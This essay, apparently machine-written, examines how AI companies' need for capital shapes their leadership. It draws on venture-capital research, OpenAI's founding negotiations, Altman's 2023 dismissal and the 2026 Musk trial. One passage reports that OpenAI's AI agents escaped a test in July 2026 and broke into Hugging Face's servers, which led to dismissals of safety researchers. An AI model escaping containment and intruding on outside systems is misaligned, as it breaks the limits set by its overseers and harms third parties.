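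The working paper version of *Valuable Choices* counted an investor as prominent if it was in the top 5 percent for connections to other well-connected investors. It compared start-ups that had similar characteristics and found that those with a prominent investor were more likely to change their chief executive. Having venture capital as such made no difference. The published version concentrates on venture capitalists and found that replacement happened more often and faster when prominent ones took part. Their influence was greatest where the chief executive would be hardest to replace, for example because they were entrenched or had specialised technical knowledge.

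The comparison accounts only for characteristics that Conti and Graham could observe. A prominent investor may have noticed something about a founder that isn't in any database and invested with a replacement already in mind. Still, the new chief executives don't look like people who would have risen to the top of these companies anyway. In 59 percent of the changes, the successor was not on the company's 2008 list of executives, and 37 percent of successors had already run another investor-backed start-up. Investors would be well placed to know people with that experience.

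Investors' influence over who leads doesn't seem to depend on any particular investor. In *Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists*, Ewens found that when a venture capitalist on a start-up's board died, the start-up became more likely to fail and less likely to go public, but its chance of replacing the chief executive didn't change. Other directors could apparently handle that part of the job. This is consistent with resource dependence, in which an investor's power comes from their position and requires little personal skill.

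Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied whether start-ups did better after replacing a founder. About 15 percent of the 11,929 start-ups in their data, all founded between 1995 and 2008, had replaced at least one founder. That is far below Wasserman's 52 percent, largely because his figure covers only founders whose companies reached a third round of financing, and many start-ups in the larger sample would have failed before then. Almost 40 percent of the replaced founders seem to have stayed at the company in another role.

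Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder made a start-up more likely to reach a successful share sale or acquisition. A simple comparison shows the opposite, but boards are more likely to step in when a company is already in trouble. To separate the effect of replacement from that of existing trouble, they used changes in 14 US states to the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. When a state made the agreements easier to enforce, fewer outside executives were free to take a new job, so boards replaced fewer founders, regardless of how their companies were doing. Looser enforcement had the opposite effect. The benefit of replacement was larger when the founder had held a senior executive role, and it also seemed larger when the founder left altogether.

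This method works only if the legal changes affected start-ups mainly by changing whether founders were replaced. They may not have, because non-compete agreements also affect whether a start-up can hire engineers and whether its own staff can leave. The result also applies most directly to companies that would have replaced a founder if they could have found someone suitable, and replacing a founder may not help a company that is happy with the one it has. An "attractive acquisition" is a measure of what investors want, and none of these studies recorded whether the new chief executive was better or worse at recognising dangers in the product.

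Technical knowledge may help some founders stay in charge. *Technical Specialized Knowledge and Founder Leadership at Initial Public Offering*, a study of several industries, found that founders were more likely to remain chief executive when the top management team had more specialised technical knowledge. It also found that companies that had raised more rounds of financing were less likely to have a founder in charge, as Wasserman's work would predict. Expertise can be scarce too, and a founder whose team has scarce expertise has more to bargain with. This could help explain why Sam Altman and Dario Amodei still run the companies they helped found after raising far more money than the founders in these studies.

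Another explanation is that investors chose leaders earlier, when they decided which companies to fund. Conti and Graham quote Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2010 that it preferred to fund companies "whose founder will run the company as its CEO". An investor with that policy rarely needs to remove anyone, because it can turn down founders it doesn't want as leaders. Counting replacements would then understate investors' influence on who leads. In frontier AI, this early choice is probably how investors have most affected who leads.

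### The theorists' own doubt

Pfeffer and Salancik thought it mattered little who ran an organisation. Talking About Organizations' *Resource Dependence Perspective* summarises their view that scholars, and people generally, give executives too much credit for what organisations achieve. They saw the executive's role as largely symbolic. Appointing someone outsiders trust satisfies a demand, and so does dismissing that person when things go badly, even if nobody else could have done better.

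If they were right, the need for capital could determine who leads an AI company, but that choice could have little effect on safety. A chief executive who reassures lenders would bring in money but might make the same decisions as anyone else in the position.

Their doubt seems too strong as a general rule. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) found that wages fell by 6 percent in the US and 3 percent in Denmark within five years of a company appointing a chief executive with a business degree, compared with companies whose chief executive had no such degree.

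## How the search for capital shaped OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI is only one company, but its founders left an unusually full private record. The studies of hospitals and start-ups cover many organisations but contain little evidence of this kind. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the company's replies to it, led to the release of emails, text messages and journal entries from the years when the founders were deciding how to pay for compute and who should be in charge. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts the emails in date order. The two sides of the lawsuit chose what to release, so the record may be skewed. One reader of the archive also suspected that people at this level discuss power by phone to avoid leaving written evidence.

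### Why the founders wanted a bigger computer

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015, and at first its founders worried more about hiring researchers than about buying chips. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Elon Musk that big clusters were worth having but mattered less than powerful ideas. By June 2017 Sutskever thought 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Before then, a large cluster only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

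In July he argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments, and that hardware speed therefore limits what they can discover. He wanted to increase the number of GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would have to grow exponentially after that, but he believed the company could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with less than $10 billion of hardware. That $10 billion was more than 800 times the price of the GPUs he wanted to buy, but less than a tenth of what OpenAI announced in a single funding round in February 2026.

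OpenAI needed much less money in the short term. In a November 2017 journal entry, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), co-founder Greg Brockman estimated that it would need at most $150 million in 2018 and wrote that more money wouldn't speed up the work. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Donations might have funded another year, but the founders looked for another structure because they expected to need billions later.

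Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, disliked the idea of a for-profit company and had possibly offered OpenAI more money to remain a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. That was about 1 percent of what Sutskever thought the hardware would eventually cost.

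### The contest over control

In August 2017 OpenAI's software beat a top human player at the video game Dota 2, and Musk told Altman, Brockman and Sutskever it was time for the next step. The four then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

Musk was in a strong bargaining position. Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk complained about providing 70 percent of the cash. Musk wanted more than half of the equity, the job of chief executive and the right to appoint four directors, while the other founders together would appoint three. In an email of 13 September, he said he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He said the board would grow to about 16 people as investors joined, leaving him with a quarter of the influence. Altman later testified that Musk wouldn't sign a contract promising to give up control, as Bloomberg reported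 in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

Brockman and Sutskever had already raised their concerns in late August with Shivon Zilis, an adviser who acted as a go-between for Musk. Their one fixed demand was a firm agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They were also willing to give Musk more control if he spent more time on the company, but not if he spent less. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

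On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with sole control of AGI. He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he said he hated the job.

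They were warmer towards Altman, whose answers had "turned out to be deep and correct" and who had stood up to Musk when they had not. But they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They wrote that he kept changing his reasons for wanting to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals.

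The two also criticised themselves. They had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough. No outside investor had yet put in any money. Both worried about an AGI dictatorship, but by their own account, the prospect of owning shares was enough to make them stop thinking hard about it for several weeks. This is a small case of adaptation, though they noticed and reversed it themselves.

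Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and sometimes childish, and that he needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

According to Brockman's testimony in *Musk v. Altman — Day 6*, a court report by Piedmont Exedra, Musk would resume his payments only if the other three stayed for two years, promised not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they later left, and gave him two more board seats. They refused, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. Hoffman's money seems to have weakened Musk's position, as resource dependence theory would predict.

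The founders were also bargaining over their own shares. Brockman and Sutskever had proposed 11 percent each, with a bare majority for Musk, and in August Brockman had asked in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Local News Matters, which reported on the trial, put his eventual stake at close to $30 billion. Brockman testified that equity was important but that they couldn't resolve Musk's demand for control. Because he was a defendant with a fortune at stake, his testimony alone would be weak evidence, but the emails from 2017 support it.

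### How Altman came to lead

After the talks failed, the founders considered selling digital tokens to the public, which OpenAI says could have raised $10 billion. In January 2018 Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about the plan. By the end of the month the founders had lost interest, and Musk opposed the plan, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

Musk now thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google unless it expanded dramatically. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, suggested that Tesla could pay for the research. He warned that if OpenAI instead raised money as an independent company, investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". Brockman wanted OpenAI to expand by itself and, if possible, stay a nonprofit, because he saw the moral high ground as its biggest advantage. But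 he reported that potential funders had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

The other founders didn't want to join Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes his departure to his failure to get control. In his emails from the time, Musk emphasized a different but compatible reason, that he thought Tesla could raise enough money and OpenAI couldn't.

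By March 2018 Altman was working on a way for four or five large companies to invest in exchange for a limited return. Zilis noted that the companies seemed willing to invest just to get access to the technology. In December Altman told Musk about a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. In March 2019 he wrote that the new company existed, that Hoffman and the venture investor Vinod Khosla had led its first round, and that "We made Greg chairman and me CEO". He had also tried out the structure on possible investors in the next round, who seemed to like it.

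First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The archive doesn't show why Altman was chosen over Brockman or Sutskever. He had been doing the fundraising for about a year before the announcement, so his rise resembles that of the manager in Pfeffer and Salancik's theory who knows the donors. But he had also helped to found OpenAI and lead its board, and his main rival for the job had left. In 2015 he had suggested that whoever ran the team probably shouldn't sit on the governing board, but in 2019 he did both.

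### What Microsoft got for its money

In 2016, before OpenAI needed billions of dollars, Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million and wanted OpenAI to promote its products in return. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. Altman got Microsoft to drop the promotion requirement, and the revised deal let either side leave at any time. OpenAI could be selective because it didn't yet depend on the computing.

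After Musk left, Microsoft invested billions, which was still a gamble. According to O'Brien, Microsoft's Kevin Scott testified that most people at the company doubted OpenAI's claims. By January 2023 the terms were much more demanding than in 2016. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents describing the deal, wrote that Altman's team would effectively hand control to Microsoft until it had earned back more than it had invested, and compared this to "lending the company".

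That comparison describes Microsoft's share of the profits better than its control over OpenAI. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and ten months later the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft.

### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and Brockman. The other four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned five days later.

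Former directors gave a fuller explanation at the 2026 trial. Bloomberg reported that they described a pattern in Altman's behaviour that involved his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman told the jury that he believed he was completely trustworthy.

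The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, which announced in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That account differs from the common description of the crisis as a fight between safety and money. However, the new board had already brought Altman back, and it did not publish the full review. A chief executive's honesty also matters for safety, because directors can't weigh a risk that the chief executive hides from them.

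Investors wanted Altman back but couldn't vote on it. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow. The offer was serious partly because Microsoft had the compute. A wealthy investor without a large cluster could have paid the staff but not given them the compute to train models.

Almost all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many held equity and expected to sell some of it soon, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many also liked Altman, some feared the company would collapse, and it must have been hard to refuse once most colleagues had signed. An employee could have had all of these motives, and nobody has a reliable way to separate them.

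The board made it easier for Microsoft and the staff to side with Altman. It told Microsoft almost nothing in advance and gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done wrong, so employees couldn't check the accusation against a leader they knew. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, supported his return, and Sutskever, a board member, signed the staff letter against the board.

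The staff's threat to leave was probably decisive. The board could legally have held out, but it would have controlled a company with almost no employees. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable. The board might have kept some employees on its side if it had prepared better, but it would have had to persuade a large share of the staff to risk their equity.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft got a non-voting seat, which it later gave up. This outcome reversed the usual pattern in start-ups, where investors help a board remove a founder.

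### The 2025 restructuring and the trial

The limit on investors' returns lasted until 2025. SoftBank had reserved the right to cut a large planned investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year. In October, OpenAI completed its restructuring into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation gave up its claim to all returns above the limit and received shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. SoftBank's condition had influenced OpenAI's structure, but Altman remained in charge.

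Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in April 2026, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity and enriching themselves. Altman testified that a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He said he had no direct stake in OpenAI, although he had an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Musk's lawyers also brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a financial interest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* names the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion. A chief executive with no direct stake in a company can therefore still gain from how it spends its capital.

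Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified for Musk, said the huge rewards for reaching AGI first could make safety "a secondary consideration". When OpenAI's side asked whether this would also apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI, Russell said it would.

*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* by Goldman (2026) reports that in May nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable promise. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

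### The New Yorker investigation

A month before Altman testified, the New Yorker published a long investigation of him by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports Farrow saying that they interviewed more than 100 people and obtained more than 200 pages of documents. The documents included memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former senior researcher at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters describing them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

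The article also covered how Altman pitches OpenAI to investors, regulators and world leaders, including his dealings in the Gulf. Farrow and Marantz discussed this and possible concerns about fraud with the law professor Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026).

Altman called the article "incendiary" in a post on his blog that also discussed an attack on his home. AI Productivity's *Sam Altman Responds to New Yorker Profile Questioning His Trustworthiness* treated the post as a personal reply rather than an official OpenAI statement. In court, Altman said he was an honest and trustworthy businessman.

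Both memo writers later founded competing companies, which gives them a reason to think badly of Altman now. That rivalry is a weaker reason to doubt the memos, because they wrote them while they still worked for him. Sutskever's doubts also go back to at least 2017, when he had no competing company and wanted to keep working with Altman.

### A postponed listing and three dismissals

Altman's September 2026 decision not to sell shares to the public that year looks less like a sacrifice given that OpenAI was already considering a delay until 2027 in June. It had filed a confidential prospectus, but Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13 percent on news of the possible delay. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken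 into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident can't explain why OpenAI was leaning towards a delay in June, but it may have helped make the delay firm.

Altman also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company had to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The delay in going public doesn't test this very well, because waiting for a better price would also have been in the shareholders' interest.

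In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disagreed. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

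OpenAI didn't say publicly what information the researchers had allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the researchers are right, the company is losing people with safety judgement from positions below chief executive, and a study of its leaders alone would miss this. Neither side has said that investors were involved.

### Did capital choose Altman?

Altman became OpenAI's chief executive even though Musk controlled more money. Musk was the largest donor and, according to Brockman's journal, boasted that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week. In September 2017, Altman saw a definite path to only tens of millions of dollars in donations, while Brockman and Sutskever believed OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions. No investor asks for Altman as chief executive in the emails.

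The need for capital still mattered a great deal. Without it, there would have been no for-profit company to fight over. Capital seems to have helped Altman keep his job more than it helped him get it. It gave him a year of work that made him hard to replace, and in 2023 it gave his supporters another possible employer.

The co-founders' own judgement explains the 2017 result better. They turned down Musk, their biggest donor, because they thought nobody should have sole control of AGI, and they risked running out of money to do it. This counts against the idea that the need for capital always overrides judgement about safety. Their motives were mixed, since they also wanted more equity than Musk thought they deserved. They had serious doubts about Altman too, but he became chief executive anyway. By 2019 they may have overcome those doubts or decided that they needed him.

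There is also good evidence that leaders already in place adapted. In 2015 Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". He proposed giving researchers a financial reward unrelated to what they built, to reduce conflicts of interest, and said OpenAI would support all regulation. Four years later employees could own equity in the company building the AI, and in 2025 OpenAI removed the limit on investors' returns. Each change made it easier to raise money, and Altman was there for all of them. But he had already argued in his first email to Musk on the subject that someone should get to AGI before Google, so he didn't learn to race from his investors. Microsoft's billions also can't have caused a lack of candour that his colleagues were already worried about in 2017.

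It isn't clear that another founder would have taken OpenAI in a different direction. In November 2017 Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that he held his views on the structure weakly and mainly wanted the two of them to be happy and focused. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever had decided over breakfast that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation.

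## What investors reward in a founder

The published emails from OpenAI's early years contain almost nothing about what investors wanted from a chief executive. Researchers have asked other investors what they want and observed how they choose. Their findings bear on the third premise, that the qualities that win capital are unrelated to safety judgement or work against it.

### The parts of each skill

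Each skill combines several abilities and habits, and a founder can be strong in some and weak in others. A good fundraiser is persuasive, has a good reputation and knows the right people. Optimism, a tolerance for risk and a record of keeping promises also help.

Safety judgement starts with noticing risks. It also takes calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives many events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten occur. A leader with good safety judgement also listens to bad news and will stop a project if necessary.

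| Part of fundraising skill | How it could support safety judgement | How it could conflict with it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The leader can win support for a costly delay | The leader can talk staff out of their objections |
| Reputation | The leader has more to lose from an accident | Admitting a problem is more embarrassing |
| Networks | More people can pass on a warning | Contacts who all gain from growth may miss the same dangers |
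| Optimism | The leader will attempt hard safety problems | Forecasts are too favourable |
| Tolerance of risk | The leader will risk losing an investor in order to stop | The leader accepts dangers to other people too easily |
| Keeping promises | Safety commitments are promises | So are delivery dates and payments for compute, which make stopping harder |

Optimism and calibration are probably the hardest pair to combine, because an accurate forecast for a start-up is usually discouraging. Tolerance of risk is more ambiguous. Brockman and Sutskever took a large financial risk in 2017 by refusing to let Musk control OpenAI, and more timid founders might have given in.

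### How venture capitalists say they choose

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) is the largest survey of how venture capitalists choose companies. It covered 885 investors at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. The management team was the most important factor for 47 percent of firms, while 37 percent chose something about the business, such as its product or market. More than two-thirds of investors named ability as an important quality in a team. Industry experience came second, and the other qualities listed were passion, entrepreneurial experience and teamwork. Ability and experience may include some safety judgement, but an investor could value both without thinking about safety.

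Founders also need to get a meeting. Firms considered about 100 companies for each one they funded, and only 10 percent of their deals began with a company's managers approaching them. Most of the rest came through the firms' contacts or their own searches. A founder with excellent judgement but no contacts could easily drop out at this point.

An early success then makes later ones easier. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues ran an experiment on a job site for start-ups, where they told some job seekers that a company had a top-tier investor. The same company attracted significantly more interest when job seekers were told this. Telling them that it had recently raised money made no difference, so the investor's name seems to have mattered more than the money.

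Investors may not know why they choose as they do. In a survey by Gompers and colleagues, 44 percent of firms said they often make gut decisions. Only 4 percent of the largest group the researchers contacted replied, and successful firms were probably more likely to take part. The typical firm invested in rounds of about $11 million, so the survey is better evidence about how founders get started than about who can raise $100 billion.

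### What investors respond to

A field experiment can show what investors reward without relying on their own explanations. For *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (2014), Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws sent 16,981 emails about 21 real start-ups to 4,494 investors on AngelList, a website where start-ups look for funding, in the summer of 2013. Each email described the company's idea. The researchers randomly varied whether it also mentioned the founders' backgrounds, the company's existing investors or its traction, meaning early signs of success such as revenue. Investors were used to seeing these details only when they were impressive, so they would assume a missing detail was unremarkable.

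Investors clicked to learn more in 16.5 percent of the emails they opened. Information about the founders raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points. The other two kinds of information had no statistically significant effect, though the estimate for traction was imprecise and, at 1.6 points, not much smaller. Experienced investors responded only to the founders' backgrounds, while those who had never invested responded to all three kinds of information.

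An impressive background here meant a degree from a university like Stanford or a job at a company like Google. Bernstein and colleagues argued in the published version that choosing companies this way is rational. Investors who specialised in a start-up's industry could judge its idea, yet they cared about the founders just as much, presumably because the founders would have to carry it out. But clicking on a company is only an early step towards investing in it, and Bernstein told Zimmerman (2015), in *Shai Bernstein*, that the team was studying "the initial filtering process". Famous employers and universities may select for technical skill, which helps people notice some risks, but having worked or studied at one is little evidence of how someone responds to bad news.

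Investors respond to a founder's manner as well as their background. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) studied the short videos that start-ups submit to accelerators, programmes that give young companies a small investment and some training. In the working-paper version, they used software to rate the facial expressions, voices and words in 1,139 videos, and combined the ratings into one score for positivity. Teams that scored one standard deviation higher were 3 percentage points more likely to get funding, a large difference when only 8.5 percent of all teams were funded. Teams that talked more about their own ability were less likely to get funding. Among single-gender teams, the penalty for being less positive was about nine times as large for women as for men.

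Better companies don't seem to explain why investors favoured enthusiastic founders. The relationship barely changed when Hu and Ma took account of founders' education and experience, and among the start-ups that got funding, those with more positive founders later hired fewer people, raised less money and were more likely to close. Hu and Ma think investors accepted weaker companies from enthusiastic founders and backed reserved ones only if the company was unusually promising. They don't conclude that enthusiasm itself harms a company. If they're right, selection created a trade-off between enthusiasm and company quality among funded start-ups, like the one among prominent people in AI.

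Hu and Ma then asked 102 business students to watch ten videos each and choose investments, and rewarded them for good choices and accurate forecasts. The students expected the more positive teams to survive more often, but those teams survived less often. Hu and Ma attributed 82 percent of the bias to this mistaken belief and the rest to a preference for positive people.

A founder who spends a one-minute video explaining what could go wrong would probably score badly on positivity. That founder could also learn to smile for a minute and be just as careful afterwards, since the software measured only how founders came across in the video. The accelerators invested at most $150,000 per company, while investors putting billions into a frontier developer have much longer to get to know its leaders, but more contact may not remove the bias. Hu and Ma cite Kaplan and Sorensen, who found that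 boards give too much weight to interpersonal skills when hiring chief executives. In companies with venture capital, candidates with better interpersonal skills were more likely to be hired but performed worse in the job.

### Why overconfident people get promoted

Boards judge managers partly by results, and the best result in a group often belongs to someone who took a big risk. Suppose 20 equally able managers are competing to become chief executive. Ten choose projects that are certain to earn $10 million. The other ten underestimate the danger and choose projects that earn either $20 million or nothing, with equal probability. Both kinds of project earn $10 million on average, but the top performer will almost certainly be someone who misjudged the risk, because there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one risky project succeeds.

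Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, built a mathematical model of this kind of contest. In their model, an overconfident manager is more likely than a rational one to become chief executive, even though the board is trying to maximise the company's value. This can benefit the company, because chief executives who dislike risk may turn down good projects, and some overconfidence corrects for this. Too much overconfidence leads them to make investments that destroy value, so the board dismisses extremely overconfident leaders as well as extremely timid ones.

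The most worrying result for safety is that overconfident chief executives spend too little on gathering information. People who feel sure a product is safe have less reason to pay for tests, so they are less likely to find out if they are wrong.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real boards. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* reports that overconfident chief executives are disproportionately common in innovative industries, which is consistent with the model. But confident people may also prefer to work in those industries, which could produce the same pattern with little influence from boards.

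Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership, applied this kind of research to AI in the week OpenAI dismissed and reinstated Altman. In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), he argued that a chief executive's appetite for risk can persuade people to invest in unproven technology, and that narcissists can attract investors with their confidence. He thought these traits might be tolerable in an ordinary technology company but not in AI, and pointed to the US military's psychological screening of people with access to nuclear weapons. His main evidence about Altman was a quotation about preparing for disasters, which is a weak basis for judging anyone's personality. His broader point about what attracts investors fits the research on pitches better.

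### When someone else bears the loss

Investors can have good reasons to prefer risk-takers even if they judge founders perfectly. One is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, its victims can't normally collect the rest from the shareholders. Another is diversification. A venture fund owns parts of many companies, so it can still profit when most of them fail if a few do extremely well.

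Suppose that a fund can invest $10 million in a company that will follow one of two plans:

- **Cautious plan.** The fund's stake is certain to become worth $20 million.
- **Bold plan.** The stake has a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $500 million and a 90 percent chance of becoming worthless. The 90 percent includes a 2 percent chance that the company causes an accident, fails and leaves outsiders with $5 billion of losses.

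| Average result | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund's stake | $20 million | $50 million |
| Fund's profit | $10 million | $40 million |
| Loss to outsiders | $0 | $100 million |
| Profit minus outsiders' loss | $10 million | −$60 million |

The fund prefers the bold plan, although it does more harm than good overall. If the fund had to pay for the accident itself, it would lose an average of $60 million on the bold plan and would choose the cautious one. As things stand, a founder who insists on caution costs the fund $30 million in expected profit, so the fund can choose someone else without disliking safety or even thinking about it.

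Real investors have similar targets. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, investors who aimed for a particular multiple of their money wanted 5.5 times on average, and early-stage specialists wanted 7.5 times. The cautious plan only doubles the fund's money, so it would fall well short of both targets.

Diversification protects the fund from the risks of the bold plan, but it doesn't protect anyone else. If a fund backs 30 bold companies whose results are independent, it has about a 96 percent chance of at least one big success and about a 45 percent chance of backing at least one company that causes an accident. The fund's successes pay for its failures, but they don't compensate the people its companies have hurt. Founders usually have just one company, so those who adopt their investors' attitude to risk lack the diversification that makes it sensible for the investors.

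The argument about limited liability is weaker for a company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for a $5 billion accident, and its shareholders would bear the loss. They would avoid only damages that exceeded the company's value or harm that victims couldn't trace to the company. Limited liability therefore matters most for catastrophes too big for any company to pay for and in a company's early years, when investors have the most influence over who gets to be a founder.

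Investors also become less willing to back long shots as a company grows. Late-stage specialists in the survey wanted 3.2 times their money, less than half the early-stage figure. Lenders have even less reason to want risk, since they get the same interest however well the company does. A large enough disaster could also damage everything else an investor owns, which gives diversified investors some reason to prevent one. But an investor who turns down a profitable company gives up all the profit it would have made and shares the benefit with everyone.

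### Should safety-minded founders take risks?

Kidd claimed in *AI safety undervalues founders* that "founder-mode" and concern about AI rarely go together, but he wanted to change this and get more people to start AI safety organisations. He thought the field deterred potential founders by giving researchers more status and often better pay. If he is right, part of the conflict between the two styles comes from what the field rewards and could shrink if the rewards changed. His impression is also based on people already in the field, so selection may have made the combination look rarer than it is.

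One reply to the post argued that safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors like risk-seeking founders because they can gain without limit and lose only their stake, and they like contrarian founders because contrarians' companies tend not to fail together. In AI safety, according to this reply, the possible harm is as unlimited as the possible benefit, so many varied and risky organisations don't guarantee a good result on average. The reply also cited the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone if any one of several people can go ahead with a project alone. One person's error can then start the project even if most of them correctly think it too dangerous.

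Kidd answered that most AI safety start-ups would find it hard to do much harm, because the economy already puts so much effort into making AI more capable. He made an exception for new frontier AI companies, which need the most compute capital, so the two sides disagree less about those companies than it first appears. Kidd told the reader who had pointed to the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI that he had in mind organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, which study AI systems and don't need enormous clusters.

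That reader also worried about who would pay. In most industries, customers show whether a company is doing something useful, but nobody is a natural customer for preventing a catastrophe. The reader expected many new safety companies to end up selling training environments to the big AI developers, which could speed up the work the companies had meant to make safer. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups to come out of the field, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. The reader replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would follow. If that happened, customers would have changed what the founders worked on, even if the founders were as concerned about AI as ever.

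### Why investors might want careful founders

Investors can lose a lot of money by backing a careless founder. The firms that Gompers and colleagues surveyed spent an average of 118 hours investigating a company before they invested, and called ten references. Late-stage specialists spent 184 hours and called 13. Any of these references could reveal that a founder has misled colleagues or ignored warnings. Late-stage investors also pay more attention to the business and less to the team, so charm helps a founder less with them. This matters for frontier developers because they raise most of their money after their early years.

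What investors value depends on the industry too. Only 32 percent of healthcare specialists ranked the team first, compared with 50 percent of information technology specialists. The healthcare specialists considered industry experience by far the most important quality in a team and gave much less weight to passion. Gompers and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to patents and other assets that don't depend on particular people. Investors' preference for passionate founders isn't fixed, and those who fund AI might look for different qualities if customers or regulators demanded more proof of safety.

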